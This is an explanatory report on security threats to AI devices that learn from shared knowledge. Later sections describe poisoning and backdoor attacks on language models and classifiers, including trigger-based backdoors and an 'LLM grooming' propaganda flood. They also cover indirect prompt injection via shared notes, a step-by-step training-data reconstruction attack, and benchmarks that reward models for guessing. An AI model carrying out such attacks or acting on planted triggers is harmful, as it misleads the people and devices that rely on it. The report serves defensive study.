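# Security threats and requirements for decentralised AI devices that learn from shared knowledge

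## How devices learn from shared knowledge

A decentralised AI device is a phone, personal computer, car, robot or similar machine whose AI system learns on the device and exchanges what it learns with other devices. In the more familiar arrangement, a developer trains a model on servers and a phone or computer sends requests to it over the internet, so the user gets no response if the connection or the server fails. Park and Youm (2025), in *Proposal of a Blockchain-Based Data Management System for Decentralized Artificial Intelligence Devices*, describe a system for managing the exchange between decentralised devices. These devices train on data they collect themselves, turn the result into something other devices can use, and can back up, restore or reset what they have learned.

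These devices share raw data and knowledge data. Raw data are text, images, sound, video or sensor records. Knowledge data are what a device produces by learning, such as model parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a small add-on to a model, a set of distilled examples or a written note. Either kind can be false, and sharing can let one poisoned item reach many devices. Poisoning means corrupting what a system learns through the data or model updates it learns from.

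AI systems also create falsehoods. A deepfake is a synthetic or altered image, recording or video that passes for a real one. Fake news is invented or distorted reporting presented as journalism, and language models can write it in bulk. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact without anyone intending it. When a device trains on any of these and shares the result, the falsehood becomes knowledge data.

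### Why devices share

A single device may encounter some situations too rarely to learn much from them. A car on a daily commute, for example, may meet an icy bend only twice a winter. *CollectiveFL* (2025) responds to this shortage of local data, and to the limited memory and computing power of small devices, by letting each device take knowledge from several selected neighbours without a remote server. In tests on 13 public datasets, sharing improved local learning in 55 of 63 cases and raised the accuracy of individual tasks by up to 14.1%. It did not improve learning in the other eight cases.

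*A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge* (Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "shared-experience lifelong learning" for the general idea of devices learning from each other. In lifelong learning, the model on each device keeps learning from a stream of changing tasks after its release. The long-standing obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites the parameters that earlier tasks relied on. Sharing lets a device that faces an unfamiliar task start from what another device has already learned, so it need not repeat a damaging or dangerous mistake to learn from it.

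Devices must also be able to work without a server's help. Soltoggio and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover, which cannot wait for a server's answer because a signal to Mars and back takes between 6 and 40 minutes. A car in a tunnel has a milder version of the same problem. A device that works independently has to run the model, train it and handle communication with one battery and one processor.

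*Policy Search, Retrieval, and Composition via Task Similarity in Collaborative Agentic Systems* (Nath, Peridis et al., 2025) reports a test of a method named MOSAIC on 28 simulated agents. Each had its own task of finding the only path through a branching tree of images that earned a reward. In the deepest trees, the probability of a reward was about one in 130 million. Agents that shared knowledge reached a total score of 26.0 out of 28 and failed 2 tasks on average, while agents that learned alone scored 9.6 and failed 18. Agents on shallow trees succeeded early, and their knowledge then helped agents on deeper ones. However, the tasks came in four families of seven related problems, so there was always useful knowledge to share.

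### What passes between devices

Soltoggio and colleagues compare the things devices can share by the computation they need beforehand, the bandwidth they use and the privacy they preserve. The more a device learns before it sends anything, the less it has to send. Their comparison does not rate how easily a recipient can inspect an item, which matters a great deal for security. Park and Youm's plans for checking suggest that raw data is easier to inspect than knowledge data, because their checkers examine raw data directly but test knowledge data by watching a device that has learned from it. The last column of the table extends that reasoning to the other things devices can share.

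| What the device sends | Bandwidth | Privacy | Inspection by the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data samples | High for images and video | Weak, since the recipient sees the records | Direct, though slow in bulk |
| Model updates | One number for each parameter changed, again in every round | Better than raw data, but updates can leak information | Hard: the numbers have no readable meaning |
| Whole model parameters | Often far below the data behind them | As for updates | By running the model and testing its behaviour |
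| Adapters and masks | Low | As for updates | By testing, and only inside the model they fit |
| Text notes and symbols | Low | Depends on what the writer leaves out | Direct, but a readable claim can still be false |

A model update is the change in parameters that a device computes from its own data. Sharing the update instead of the data keeps the data on the device but does not hide them completely. Singh, Lu and colleagues point out in *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI* that attackers can sometimes reconstruct training examples from a model.

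Adapters and masks are partial models. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that adjusts a large model for one purpose, so two devices with the same large model can exchange the adapter alone. A mask is a pattern of switches. In MOSAIC every agent holds an identical network with frozen weights Φ and learns a score φ for each weight. The working network is

Φ ⊙ g(φ),

where g turns every positive score into 1 and every other score into 0, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Learning a task therefore means choosing which weights to leave on. A mask is useless to a device with a different Φ, and no reader could tell from its ones and zeros what behaviour it switches on. An earlier version of the system, which Nath, Peridis and colleagues (2023), in *Sharing Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Knowledge via Modulating Masks*, described, sent the scores themselves. Binary masks would save much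 bandwidth, but the recipient would have to set up new scores before it could train further.

Unlike masks, text can carry knowledge between different models. In *OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), three agents play Minecraft in separate worlds and never change their models' parameters. They write notes on what worked and what failed, and every two game days a program merges the notes into a shared graph of linked concepts. They also share small programs unaltered for other agents to run. A new group of agents built on a different language model could use the accumulated knowledge. Agents with sharing, memory and reflection survived better and progressed further than agents with none of these, but the comparison cannot isolate what sharing contributed.

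OpenKAGE protects privacy partly by never giving the merging program an agent's private memories. It also relies on the language model to follow an instruction to keep coordinates and dates out of the shareable notes. *ADKO* (2026) uses "knowledge tokens", which combine compact numerical summaries with insights in ordinary language.

### Server, peers or repository

In federated learning, a central server sends a shared model to many devices, each device computes an update from its own data, and the server combines the updates to improve the model. Google introduced the technique in 2016 and has used it for Gboard, its Android keyboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao et al., 2026) reports that Google has now moved the computation of updates from phones to servers. Each phone encrypts its training examples and uploads them to a trusted execution environment,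 server hardware that keeps its contents hidden even from the operator. The hardware can obtain the decryption key only for programs that Google has already published in a public log.

The newer system has much greater coverage. For a Japanese keyboard model, the older system drew contributions from 8.5 million of 35.5 million available devices in 38 days. The newer one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. But a phone that uploads examples for a server to learn from is not, in that respect, a decentralised AI device. The term "federated" now describes who controls the data and may no longer indicate where the learning happens. Because the operator cannot read the uploads, any check for poisoning by false examples has to run inside the published program.

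Singh and colleagues object to the server for another reason: whoever runs it decides who takes part and who gets the result. Exchange between peers removes it. A MOSAIC agent keeps a list of other agents' network addresses and goes through these steps:

1. It summarises its task as a list of numbers, computed from 128 samples of what it observed, did and earned, and sends the summary to all its peers.
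2. Each peer replies with a summary of its own task and its current performance score.
3. The agent keeps only peers whose task is similar enough (a cosine similarity above 0.5) and whose score is higher than its own.
4. It requests the masks of those peers and blends them with its own.

An agent's initial blend of masks depends on its own performance. If its score is r, on a scale from 0 to 1, and it has received K masks, its own mask starts with weight 0.5 + 0.5r and each borrowed mask with 0.5(1 − r)/K. For example, an agent with a score of 0.2 and four borrowed masks gives its own mask a weight of 0.6 and each of the others 0.1. Training then adjusts the weights. The lower an agent's score, the more initial weight it gives to borrowed masks, which it chooses using scores that other agents report about themselves. Relying on these scores is harmless in a simulation where every agent runs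 the same code and reports its score honestly.

A repository stores what one device learns so that another can use it later, without both being online at the same time. It is also a natural place to check what devices share. The shared graph in OpenKAGE is a repository with a light check. Its merging program records when several agents confirm a claim and tries to reconcile contradictions, but it also admits unconfirmed claims, which then await support. Park and Youm want a separate party to examine each item before any device learns from it.

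### One driving lesson in Park and Youm's repository

Their design uses hashes, digital signatures and a blockchain. A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file; if anyone changes the file, the value changes. The holder of a secret key computes a digital signature from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can use it to confirm who signed the message and that it is unaltered. A blockchain is a ledger, or ordered list of records, that many computers hold copies of. They must agree before adding a new record, which makes it difficult to rewrite old ones unnoticed. Large files would overload such a ledger, so Park and Youm store them elsewhere ("off-chain") and put only their hashes and some short records on the ledger ("on-chain").

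Suppose a car has learned to brake early on a downhill bend that freezes before the rest of the road. The car is the producer. Its camera and sensor records of the bend are raw data, and the adapter it has trained on them is knowledge data. The car should first remove personal information, such as other cars' number plates, from the records. The records and the adapter then go to a supplier, which stores and distributes them. The supplier may be a company that pays for the data, or the producer itself. The raw data are encrypted in transit.

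Before the supplier can store anything, the system checks its identity and turns it away if it has distributed unreliable data. An accepted supplier places the two files in off-chain storage and writes its identifier and the files' hashes to the ledger, so the lesson enters the repository before anyone has examined it.

That is the validator's job. The validator also proves its identity, fetches the files, recomputes their hashes and compares them with the ledger. A match shows that these are the files the supplier registered, but not whether braking early on that bend is a good idea, so the validator also checks the content. It inspects the raw data for personal information, false or manipulated material, bias and intellectual property infringement. It tests the adapter by having a device learn it, then reviewing the device's task performance and the answers to a questionnaire.

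Park and Youm list privacy, bias, violence, addiction, cruelty, sexuality and gambling as the things to test for in knowledge data. They list factual error only for raw data, and they don't list unsafe driving for either type. In this example, a validator who followed the list for knowledge data could approve an adapter that makes cars brake too late.

The validator stores its detailed findings off-chain and their hash on-chain, then deletes its copies of the files. If the findings are bad, the supplier has to remove the lesson. If they are good, a second car, the consumer, can request it. The system also checks the consumer's identity and refuses any device that has produced deepfakes, fake news or hallucinations. Language models sometimes hallucinate, so this rule needs a threshold, which Park and Youm do not set.

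An admitted car downloads the files and checks their hashes against the ledger, then does the same for the validator's findings. It proceeds only if all the hashes match and the verdict is positive. It then learns from the lesson and its own records together. Park and Youm leave the question of how it can do this without losing older skills to research on continual learning, also called lifelong learning. They recommend digital signatures to stop any party from later denying what it did, but do not include signing as a step in the flow.

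### What exists and what remains a proposal

Federated learning is in everyday use. Google has used it, and so has Apple, for speech recognition in Siri and for its keyboard. The models are small. Daly and colleagues have so far trained models of up to 10 million parameters on the new system. The survey *Federated Learning* (2025) describes vehicles and roadside equipment that build joint models to choose routes and avoid collisions, which is the closest example to the driving lesson above.

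Agents that share memory exist as research systems and, in a looser form, outside research. *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (2026) examines communities of agents on OpenClaw, a platform for personal AI agents, and finds that they pass practical knowledge to one another without a designed curriculum, supported by little more than message channels and reputation signals. Exchange of model parts between peers is at an earlier stage, since the evidence for MOSAIC comes from simulations and the evidence for CollectiveFL from public datasets. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists CollEdge, a fellowship at the Swiss university EPFL that aims to combine lifelong learning with federated learning without a server and test the combination in healthcare, robotics and battery monitoring, but the entry gives no results.

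In a 2024 survey of the field, Soltoggio and colleagues found no common protocol for exchanging machine-learned knowledge and suggested that standards, and perhaps even a shared language, would be necessary. Park and Youm's repository is being developed into a standard at the International Organization for Standardization and at a Korean industry body, but it is still a design, with no prototype or measurements. Park and Youm derive five security requirements from five threats. They leave methods for validating raw data and knowledge data to future work, although the second car has little besides such validation to help it decide whether to trust the first.

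## Attackers, threats and matching requirements

Before devices learn from one another, security engineers need a threat model, which sets out what the system must protect, who might attack it, and what each attacker can read or change. Park and Youm name five threats to their repository and match each one with a security requirement. The threats include theft, malware, collusion and impersonation, but Park and Youm do not separately list the simplest attack, in which a properly registered participant submits a false lesson.

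### What needs protecting

Computer security traditionally has three goals: confidentiality, integrity and availability. *SoK* (Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues, 2024), a survey of AI on phones, wearables and other small devices, adopts all three. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read the data. Integrity means nobody has altered the data without permission. Availability means a device can reach the data and the service when it needs them. In the driving lesson, confidentiality protects the camera records of the bend, integrity protects the adapter on its way from one car to the other, and availability lets the second car fetch the lesson before winter.

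Sharing knowledge adds two requirements, identity and truth. A device needs to know who supplied and who validated an item, and whether the item is correct. Truth is separate from integrity. If a faulty sensor leads the first car to learn that the bend never freezes, the car's adapter can reach the second car unaltered and still be wrong.

All of this is harder to protect on small devices than in a data centre. Wingarz and colleagues point out that an operator can monitor a central system without gaps, while small devices have much weaker protection against tampering. The owner of a wearable may also be the only person who maintains it, so there may be no security team.

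### Who might attack

In the data flow that Park and Youm describe, each participant has different powers. The table lists these powers and also covers outsiders and devices that are wrong but not malicious.

| Attacker | Can read | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | The public ledger, including hashes and identifiers | Web pages and other public material that devices learn from; more after a break-in |
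| Malicious producer | Its own records and knowledge | The whole item, before anyone computes a hash |
| Malicious supplier | Everything it collects | Items before it registers them; whether and when it removes bad ones |
| Malicious validator | The items it checks | The verdict |
| Compromised device | Its own data and keys, and every item it has obtained | What it knows and what it passes on, under a genuine identity |
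| Honest device in error | What any device can read | What it passes on, without intending to mislead |

An outsider can introduce false data without breaking into any system. Park and Youm list web browsing as one way producers collect data, so a false web page can become raw data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) warns in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that an attacker with little money could control part of the public datasets that developers use for training.

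A producer is better placed to attack, because it controls the content from the start. It can falsify training data, which NIST calls data poisoning, or tamper with a model's parameters, which NIST calls model poisoning. A supplier can do the same before it registers an item. It can also be slow to take down an item that a validator has rejected, since Park and Youm leave removal to the supplier. A validator cannot alter an item without causing a mismatch with the ledger, but it can approve one it knows is bad.

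NIST also classifies attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most send queries and see the answers. Gray-box attackers fall in between, and members of systems that share model parts tend to have this level of knowledge. The MOSAIC agents, for example, all hold an identical frozen network, so a dishonest agent would know its peers' model but not their training records. Defenders in such a system therefore cannot assume that an attacker doesn't know the model.

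An honest device that makes errors belongs in the threat model even though it is not an attacker, because a hallucination does the same damage to the next learner as a deliberate falsehood. The difference matters afterwards, when the operator has to decide whether to repair the device or exclude it. Park and Youm ask for identity management that can tell malfunctioning devices from malicious ones, but they leave open how it would do so.

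### Five threats and five requirements

| Threat | Attacker | Path | Effect | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | A thief | Copies data from a supplier, the repository or a device and sells it illegally | Devices learn from stolen, unvalidated data and produce falsehoods | Encrypt stored raw data and knowledge data |
| Contamination of knowledge data | Whoever plants the malware | Malware alters the knowledge stored on a device | The device malfunctions or shuts down | Store a hash of the knowledge and check it before use |
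| Abuse of validator authority | A validator and a supplier working together | The validator deliberately approves bad data | Devices learn from it and produce falsehoods | Audit validators regularly and shut out dishonest ones |
| Theft of a device's identity | A malicious device | Requests data under the stolen identity | The impostor gets the data and the victim may get the bill | Issue credentials to devices and verify them |
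| Theft of a validator's identity | An impostor | Issues false verdicts in the validator's name | Devices learn from bad data and produce falsehoods | Issue credentials to validators and verify them |

Both kinds of credential use decentralised identifiers. The holder proves control of an identifier with a cryptographic key, so the system needs no single central issuer. A credential is a signed statement about the holder that others can check. Park and Youm want a device's credential to name its developer, owner and operator and to keep a history of changes, so that the record stays correct when someone sells a car. For validators, they also want an auditor to review the logs at least monthly and the detailed findings at least quarterly.

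Each requirement reduces its threat but does not remove it. Every authorised consumer receives the decryption keys and could resell what it decrypts. Malware that can alter a device's knowledge may also be able to replace the stored hash. An audit may come weeks after devices have learned from a bad item. A thief who has a device's secret key can pass the credential check. Only the audit addresses whether a lesson is true, and only indirectly, through the validator's methods.

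The list also leaves some roles less protected than others. Park and Youm have the system authenticate suppliers, but they don't list theft of a supplier's identity as a threat or include a requirement for supplier credentials. A thief posing as a trusted supplier could register false items and get the real supplier banned. A producer that is neither a supplier nor a consumer never identifies itself to the system. The ledger entry for an item carries the supplier's identifier, so anyone tracing a false lesson to its origin would have to ask the supplier.

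### Generated falsehoods as the next device's input

Deepfakes, fake news and hallucinations appear in three of the five threats (data theft, validator abuse and theft of a validator's identity), each time as the output of a device that has learned from bad data. These outputs can also be the bad data that another device learns from. For example, a phone might hallucinate a speed limit and write it into a note that a car then learns from. None of the five threats covers this case, because it involves no thief, malware or dishonest validator.

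Park and Youm list only threats specific to the proposed repository. They leave out general IT services, which they take to include chatbots and tools that generate images, video and voices. That is a reasonable limit for a design paper, but the output of those tools can still enter the repository. A producer can make a false video with an ordinary video generator and submit it as raw data.

The design guards against this by having the validator inspect raw data and by banning devices that have generated falsehoods. However, the ban only stops a device from downloading knowledge, so a banned device could still pass its own knowledge to a supplier in good standing. Park and Youm say only that the system "could" restrict a malicious producer by restricting its supplier.

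They also expect that a device without access to validated data will fall behind, and that its falsehoods will become sloppier and easier to spot. They offer no measurements to support this, and it seems doubtful if the device's owner can install a better generator from elsewhere.

### A registered producer with a false lesson

A producer with a genuine identity and an honest supplier can still submit a plausible falsehood. Encryption will protect the falsehood in storage, the hash will confirm that nobody has altered it, and every credential will be valid. In *SoK*, a survey of blockchain-based AI, Lui, Sun and colleagues (2024) note more generally that a ledger nobody can rewrite helps auditors but cannot by itself prevent poisoning.

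Park and Youm partly address this with a validation step. An independent validator might well recognise a crude forgery, or find that an adapter makes a test car drive badly. A claim about a particular bend in the road is harder to check without visiting it, and the criteria for knowledge data don't cover factual errors anyway.

A careful producer can make poison that ordinary tests miss. A backdoor is planted behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present. Lui and colleagues planted one in a small classifier of clothing pictures by adding a 3-by-3-pixel mark to a few of the training pictures. With 0.5% of the training set poisoned and no defence, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer for 98.4% of marked pictures. It was right on 91.7% of unmarked pictures, and this hardly changed when they raised the share of poison to 5%. A validator who tried the classifier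 on ordinary pictures would therefore have had little reason to reject it, although this was a laboratory test on a single computer.

Attackers can also exploit systems that keep learning. NIST describes detectors for attacks on industrial plants, which operators often retrain on recent sensor readings because normal conditions drift over time. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the detector learns to treat them as normal and misses the real attack later. A car that updates its model of a normal road from recent experience has a similar weakness.

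Research on shared learning often assumes that agents are honest. Soltoggio and colleagues define their subject as agents that share knowledge "not to deceive or undermine" one another, and under that assumption they argue that everyone can benefit. Later in the same paper, they name deception as one of two main risks. They warn that knowledge from other agents might be wrong or designed to mislead, and that the speed of automatic sharing could make the consequences worse than with ordinary information. These positions are compatible because the first defines a research problem and the second concerns a system in use, but results that depend on honest agents are not evidence that sharing is safe among strangers.

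Soltoggio and colleagues suggest limiting the exchange to a closed group of trusted agents or, "even more effectively", testing knowledge before use. Agents might also check whether new knowledge fits their own objectives. A closed group keeps out strangers, but it doesn't protect against a trusted member that is mistaken or has been taken over by malware. This is a good reason to prefer testing, although it is the least developed part of Park and Youm's design. Soltoggio and colleagues also warn that without central governance it may be unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong.

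### Many identities, overload and leaks

In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many participants. Wingarz and colleagues call federated learning inherently vulnerable to this because the computation is spread over many devices. In a repository, a banned supplier could return under a new name. If a system counts confirmations, as OpenKAGE's merging program does, one attacker could also confirm its own claim many times.

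Park and Youm's device credentials would help a little because they name the owner, so the system could detect that one person controls a thousand devices. But it has no rule for what to do next, and a fleet operator might control that many for legitimate reasons.

Payment makes false identities more attractive. Lui and colleagues describe free-riding in systems that reward contributors, where a participant uploads a stolen adapter, perhaps slightly altered, and claims the reward. Park and Youm expect devices to trade their knowledge, so the same fraud could be profitable in their repository. Under data theft, they consider only thieves who sell the stolen data illegally, not those who register it as their own. A hash comparison would not expose the theft if the thief had altered the file.

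Denial of service means making a system unavailable, usually by overloading it. If an attack made the repository unavailable, decentralised devices could keep using the lessons they already have, but they would receive no new lessons and no updated verdicts on old ones.

Validators look like the easiest target. Submitting an item takes far less effort than having a device learn it and testing the result, so a flood of worthless items could crowd out the legitimate ones. NIST also lists attacks on the models themselves, such as poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance. It includes energy-latency attacks too, in which an attacker needs only the ability to send queries to increase a model's energy use or response time. These attacks could be serious for a battery-powered device.

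Leakage through shared parameters is a threat to confidentiality that encryption cannot stop, because the intended recipient is the one who does the spying. Wingarz and colleagues describe several forms. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data, using the fact that models behave slightly differently on examples they have trained on. In property inference, the attacker learns something general about a participant's data. A reconstruction attack goes further and tries to recover the records themselves:

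1. The attacker obtains the update that a device computed from its private data.
2. The attacker invents a dummy input and computes the update that it would produce.
3. The attacker adjusts the dummy until its update matches the real one.

The dummy record is then close to the original, in some cases pixel for pixel. Removing the central server does not help, since each device can then observe its neighbours' updates directly. Exchanging finished models is probably safer than exchanging updates every round, because attackers who have only a finished model tend to recover something averaged or generalised, though it can still come close to an original.

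Park and Youm list better privacy as a key feature of their system and say its devices do not share personal information with one another. Their validators test knowledge data for privacy problems, which may catch a model that repeats a name or an address. But the validators' questionnaire is unlikely to reveal what a determined attacker could work out from the parameters.

### The list beside wider standards

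A threat model for decentralised devices needs both NIST's taxonomy and Park and Youm's list, because the two overlap little. NIST's taxonomy covers attacks that exploit how models learn from data, and leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to conventional cybersecurity. Park and Youm's list mostly covers threats that NIST leaves out: stolen files, malware, corrupt officials and stolen identities.

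NIST sorts attacks on predictive systems, such as classifiers, by whether they harm availability, integrity or privacy, and by what the attacker controls, which may be the training data, the model, the inputs at the time of use or the source code. The malicious producer, the overload attack and the leak through shared parameters all fit this scheme. For generative systems NIST adds indirect prompt injection, which Park and Youm do not list. In this attack, the attacker hides instructions in material that a language model will read. This matters for devices that exchange text notes, because a note could contain a command as well as a false claim.

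NIST's taxonomy is incomplete too, because it excludes failures without an attacker, such as plain inaccuracy and hallucinations that no one induced. NIST also cautions that widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptography can offer, and that engineers adopt many protections because they appear to work in practice. Among Park and Youm's requirements, encryption, hashes and credentials rely on cryptography, while detecting a poisoned lesson depends on the less certain methods.

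A European standard approaches the problem through the duties of organisations. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) comes from the European standards body for telecommunications and has 13 principles, which run from design to disposal. Like Park and Youm, it calls for hashes, so that recipients can verify a model's components, and for an audit trail. It goes beyond them in several places:

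- Threat models should cover data poisoning and attacks that extract training data, and developers should review them regularly.
- Those responsible must check and clean data when they design a model, and again when continuous learning leads to a revision.
- Developers must record how they obtained public training data, because discovery of poison is likely to come after training, if it comes at all.
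- Developers and operators must have a recovery plan, and operators should be able to restore a known good state.

The rule on continuous learning applies directly to devices that never stop training, but it is unclear who would carry it out. ETSI assigns duties to developers, system operators and data custodians, and defines a developer as anyone responsible for creating or adapting a model, including individuals. Read literally, this could include the owner of a phone whose model adapts every day. Wingarz and colleagues note the same overlap in roles, since people who retrain and host their own models are both users and providers. In practice, the manufacturer would probably have to build the checks into the device. ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to endorse it or publish an equivalent.

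Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act makes some of these requirements law for systems it classes as high-risk. Many phones and personal computers would not count as high-risk. High-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, they must also have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning, misleading inputs and attacks on confidentiality. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits an outsider better than a registered producer, though the mention of poisoning suggests a broader aim. The duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment of July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

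### Plans for a dedicated standard

Park and Youm announced two standards projects in August 2025. Project group PG502 of the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a Korean industry body, was to develop security and privacy requirements for the repository. The system itself was to go to the International Organization for Standardization's ISO/TC 307/JWG 4, a joint working group on security, privacy and identity for blockchains.

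By June 2026 the ISO group had published two technical reports, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue page *ISO/TC 307/JWG 4*. One is an overview of ledger-based systems for managing the identity of people and connected objects, so it has some bearing on device credentials. The other is an overview of how to protect personal information on ledgers. Technical reports do not set requirements, and neither of these is about AI devices or the knowledge they share. The page lists only published work, so a draft based on Park and Youm's design may still be in progress.

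## How a device learns a generated falsehood

A false item can reach a device's answers in two ways. If the device trains on the item, the model's parameters change, and the model may then produce the falsehood without looking it up. If the device only saves the item in a memory or document store, the falsehood stays outside the model until the device retrieves it for a matching question. A phone that adapts its model to its owner uses the first route. The Minecraft agents in OpenKAGE, which write notes and never change their parameters, use the second. The two routes differ in how much poisoned data an attacker needs, how long the falsehood lasts and how the owner can remove it.

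### Deepfakes, fake news and hallucinations as poison

| | Deepfake | Generated fake news | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Usually to deceive | To deceive or persuade | None |
| Medium | Images, video and voices, and now sensor readings | Mostly text on web pages | Whatever the model produces, most often text |
| Volume | Probably low, since a convincing fake needs a particular target | Up to millions of articles a year | A share of everything the device produces |
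| Does the source know it is false? | The maker does, but a device that records it does not | The maker often does, but sites that copy it may not | No |

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, is the best-known case of propaganda published in sheer volume. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimates that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year (*Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists). The sites have no search function, many scroll badly, and obvious mistranslations remain, which suggests that human readers are not the main audience. The project calls the tactic "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with material so that large language models (LLMs) absorb it. Much of the output is existing propaganda translated by machine, so it is only loosely "generated".

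Deepfakes can imitate sensor data as well as faces. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes generators that can synthesise thermal readings, operators' voice commands and the point clouds produced by a car's laser scanner. Older attacks replayed genuine recordings, whereas these forgeries are new and physically consistent, so standard anomaly detectors can miss them. The paper mainly treats them as live input that deceives a machine when it has to act, but a device that keeps its sensor records for training would also learn from them later. A forged scan showing a clear road might cause a car to make one bad decision immediately and more after it has trained on the scan.

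Training at least leaves time to check whether data is authentic. Hatami and colleagues give the example of a protective relay in a power grid, which works in 4-millisecond cycles and cannot wait the 15 to 20 seconds that one authenticity test takes. A car can wait much longer than 20 seconds before learning from yesterday's drive.

An honest device can keep hallucinating for as long as it is in use, but it may be able to give some warning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that signals inside models help predict whether a statement is accurate. If devices attached such a signal to the notes they share, recipients could treat doubtful notes with more care.

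### Why an honest device hallucinates

Park and Youm blame hallucinations, deepfakes and fake news on training data that no third party has validated. Better data would reduce hallucinations but not eliminate them. Kalai and colleagues prove that ordinary training produces errors even when the training text contains none.

The proof concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a large body of text how likely different statements are. A model could avoid all errors by always answering "I don't know" or by reciting its training text, but would then be a poor model of language. For any other model, the proof links writing true statements to the apparently easier task of telling true statements from false ones.

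Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. A tester can turn any language model into a judge by accepting every statement to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The tester then tries the judge on a mixture, half of it valid statements in the proportions of the training text and half of it errors picked at random. If m is the share of the mixture that the judge gets wrong, and e is the probability that the model itself writes an error, then

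e ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model writes the statements that the judge accepts and how often those statements appear in the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining.

The judge can make two kinds of mistake, and both raise e. When it accepts an error, the model must have given that error a probability above 1/|E|, so the model will sometimes write it. When it rejects a valid statement, the model has given that statement too little probability. Because probabilities add up to one, the missing amount goes to errors, apart from the two small corrections. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test.

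For example, suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the judge's threshold is 1/364. Every date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the judge rejects them all. This is right for the errors and wrong for the valid date, so m = 1/2 and δ = 0. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, almost the same.

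Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only from text that states them. Kalai and colleagues expect a newly pretrained model's hallucination rate on such facts to be at least as high as the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% wrong.

Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of a date gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains when unsure. The questionnaire that Park and Youm's validators use would also favour devices that guess if it counted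 only correct answers.

The theory has an awkward consequence for shared learning: rare facts without a pattern, which devices have most reason to share, are the ones that language models tend to get wrong. Continual training may add to the problem. Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) in which fine-tuning a model on new information at first lowered its rate of hallucination and later raised it. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples.)

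An honest device can therefore poison the next one, which can repeat the error without hallucinating. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala has no separate notion of truth. In that framework, a fact is any statement that belongs to the kind of documents the model learns from, and any other statement is a hallucination. Under that definition, a device that trains on a false note and repeats it is reproducing a fact. Methods that keep a model close to its sources would make it repeat the note more faithfully.

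### Poison in the parameters

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text that many developers have used for training. They replaced 0.001% of its tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to spread medical errors, yet they did as well as clean models on the public tests that developers normally use to assess medical models.

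According to NYU Langone, the hospital where the research team works, an attacker could get such text into a training set by publishing false articles just before a web crawler collects pages, which happens on a roughly known schedule. The attacker could hide the articles from human visitors in invisible parts of a page. One of the team's examples was an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

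Percentage may be the wrong measure of how much poisoned text an attack needs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They gave the larger models proportionally more text, as developers do, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

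The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. Souly and colleagues measured success by the rise in perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. They counted a rise above 50 as a success, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

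In the training sets that Souly and colleagues used, the medical result's dose of 0.001% would be about 70 documents for the smallest model and about 1,550 for the largest. If the effect depends on the number of documents, the same percentage could be too little for a small model and far more than enough for a large one.

Fine-tuning, which is closer to what a decentralised device does when it learns from others, gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. A device therefore cannot rely on a large supply of clean examples to offset a few poisoned ones.

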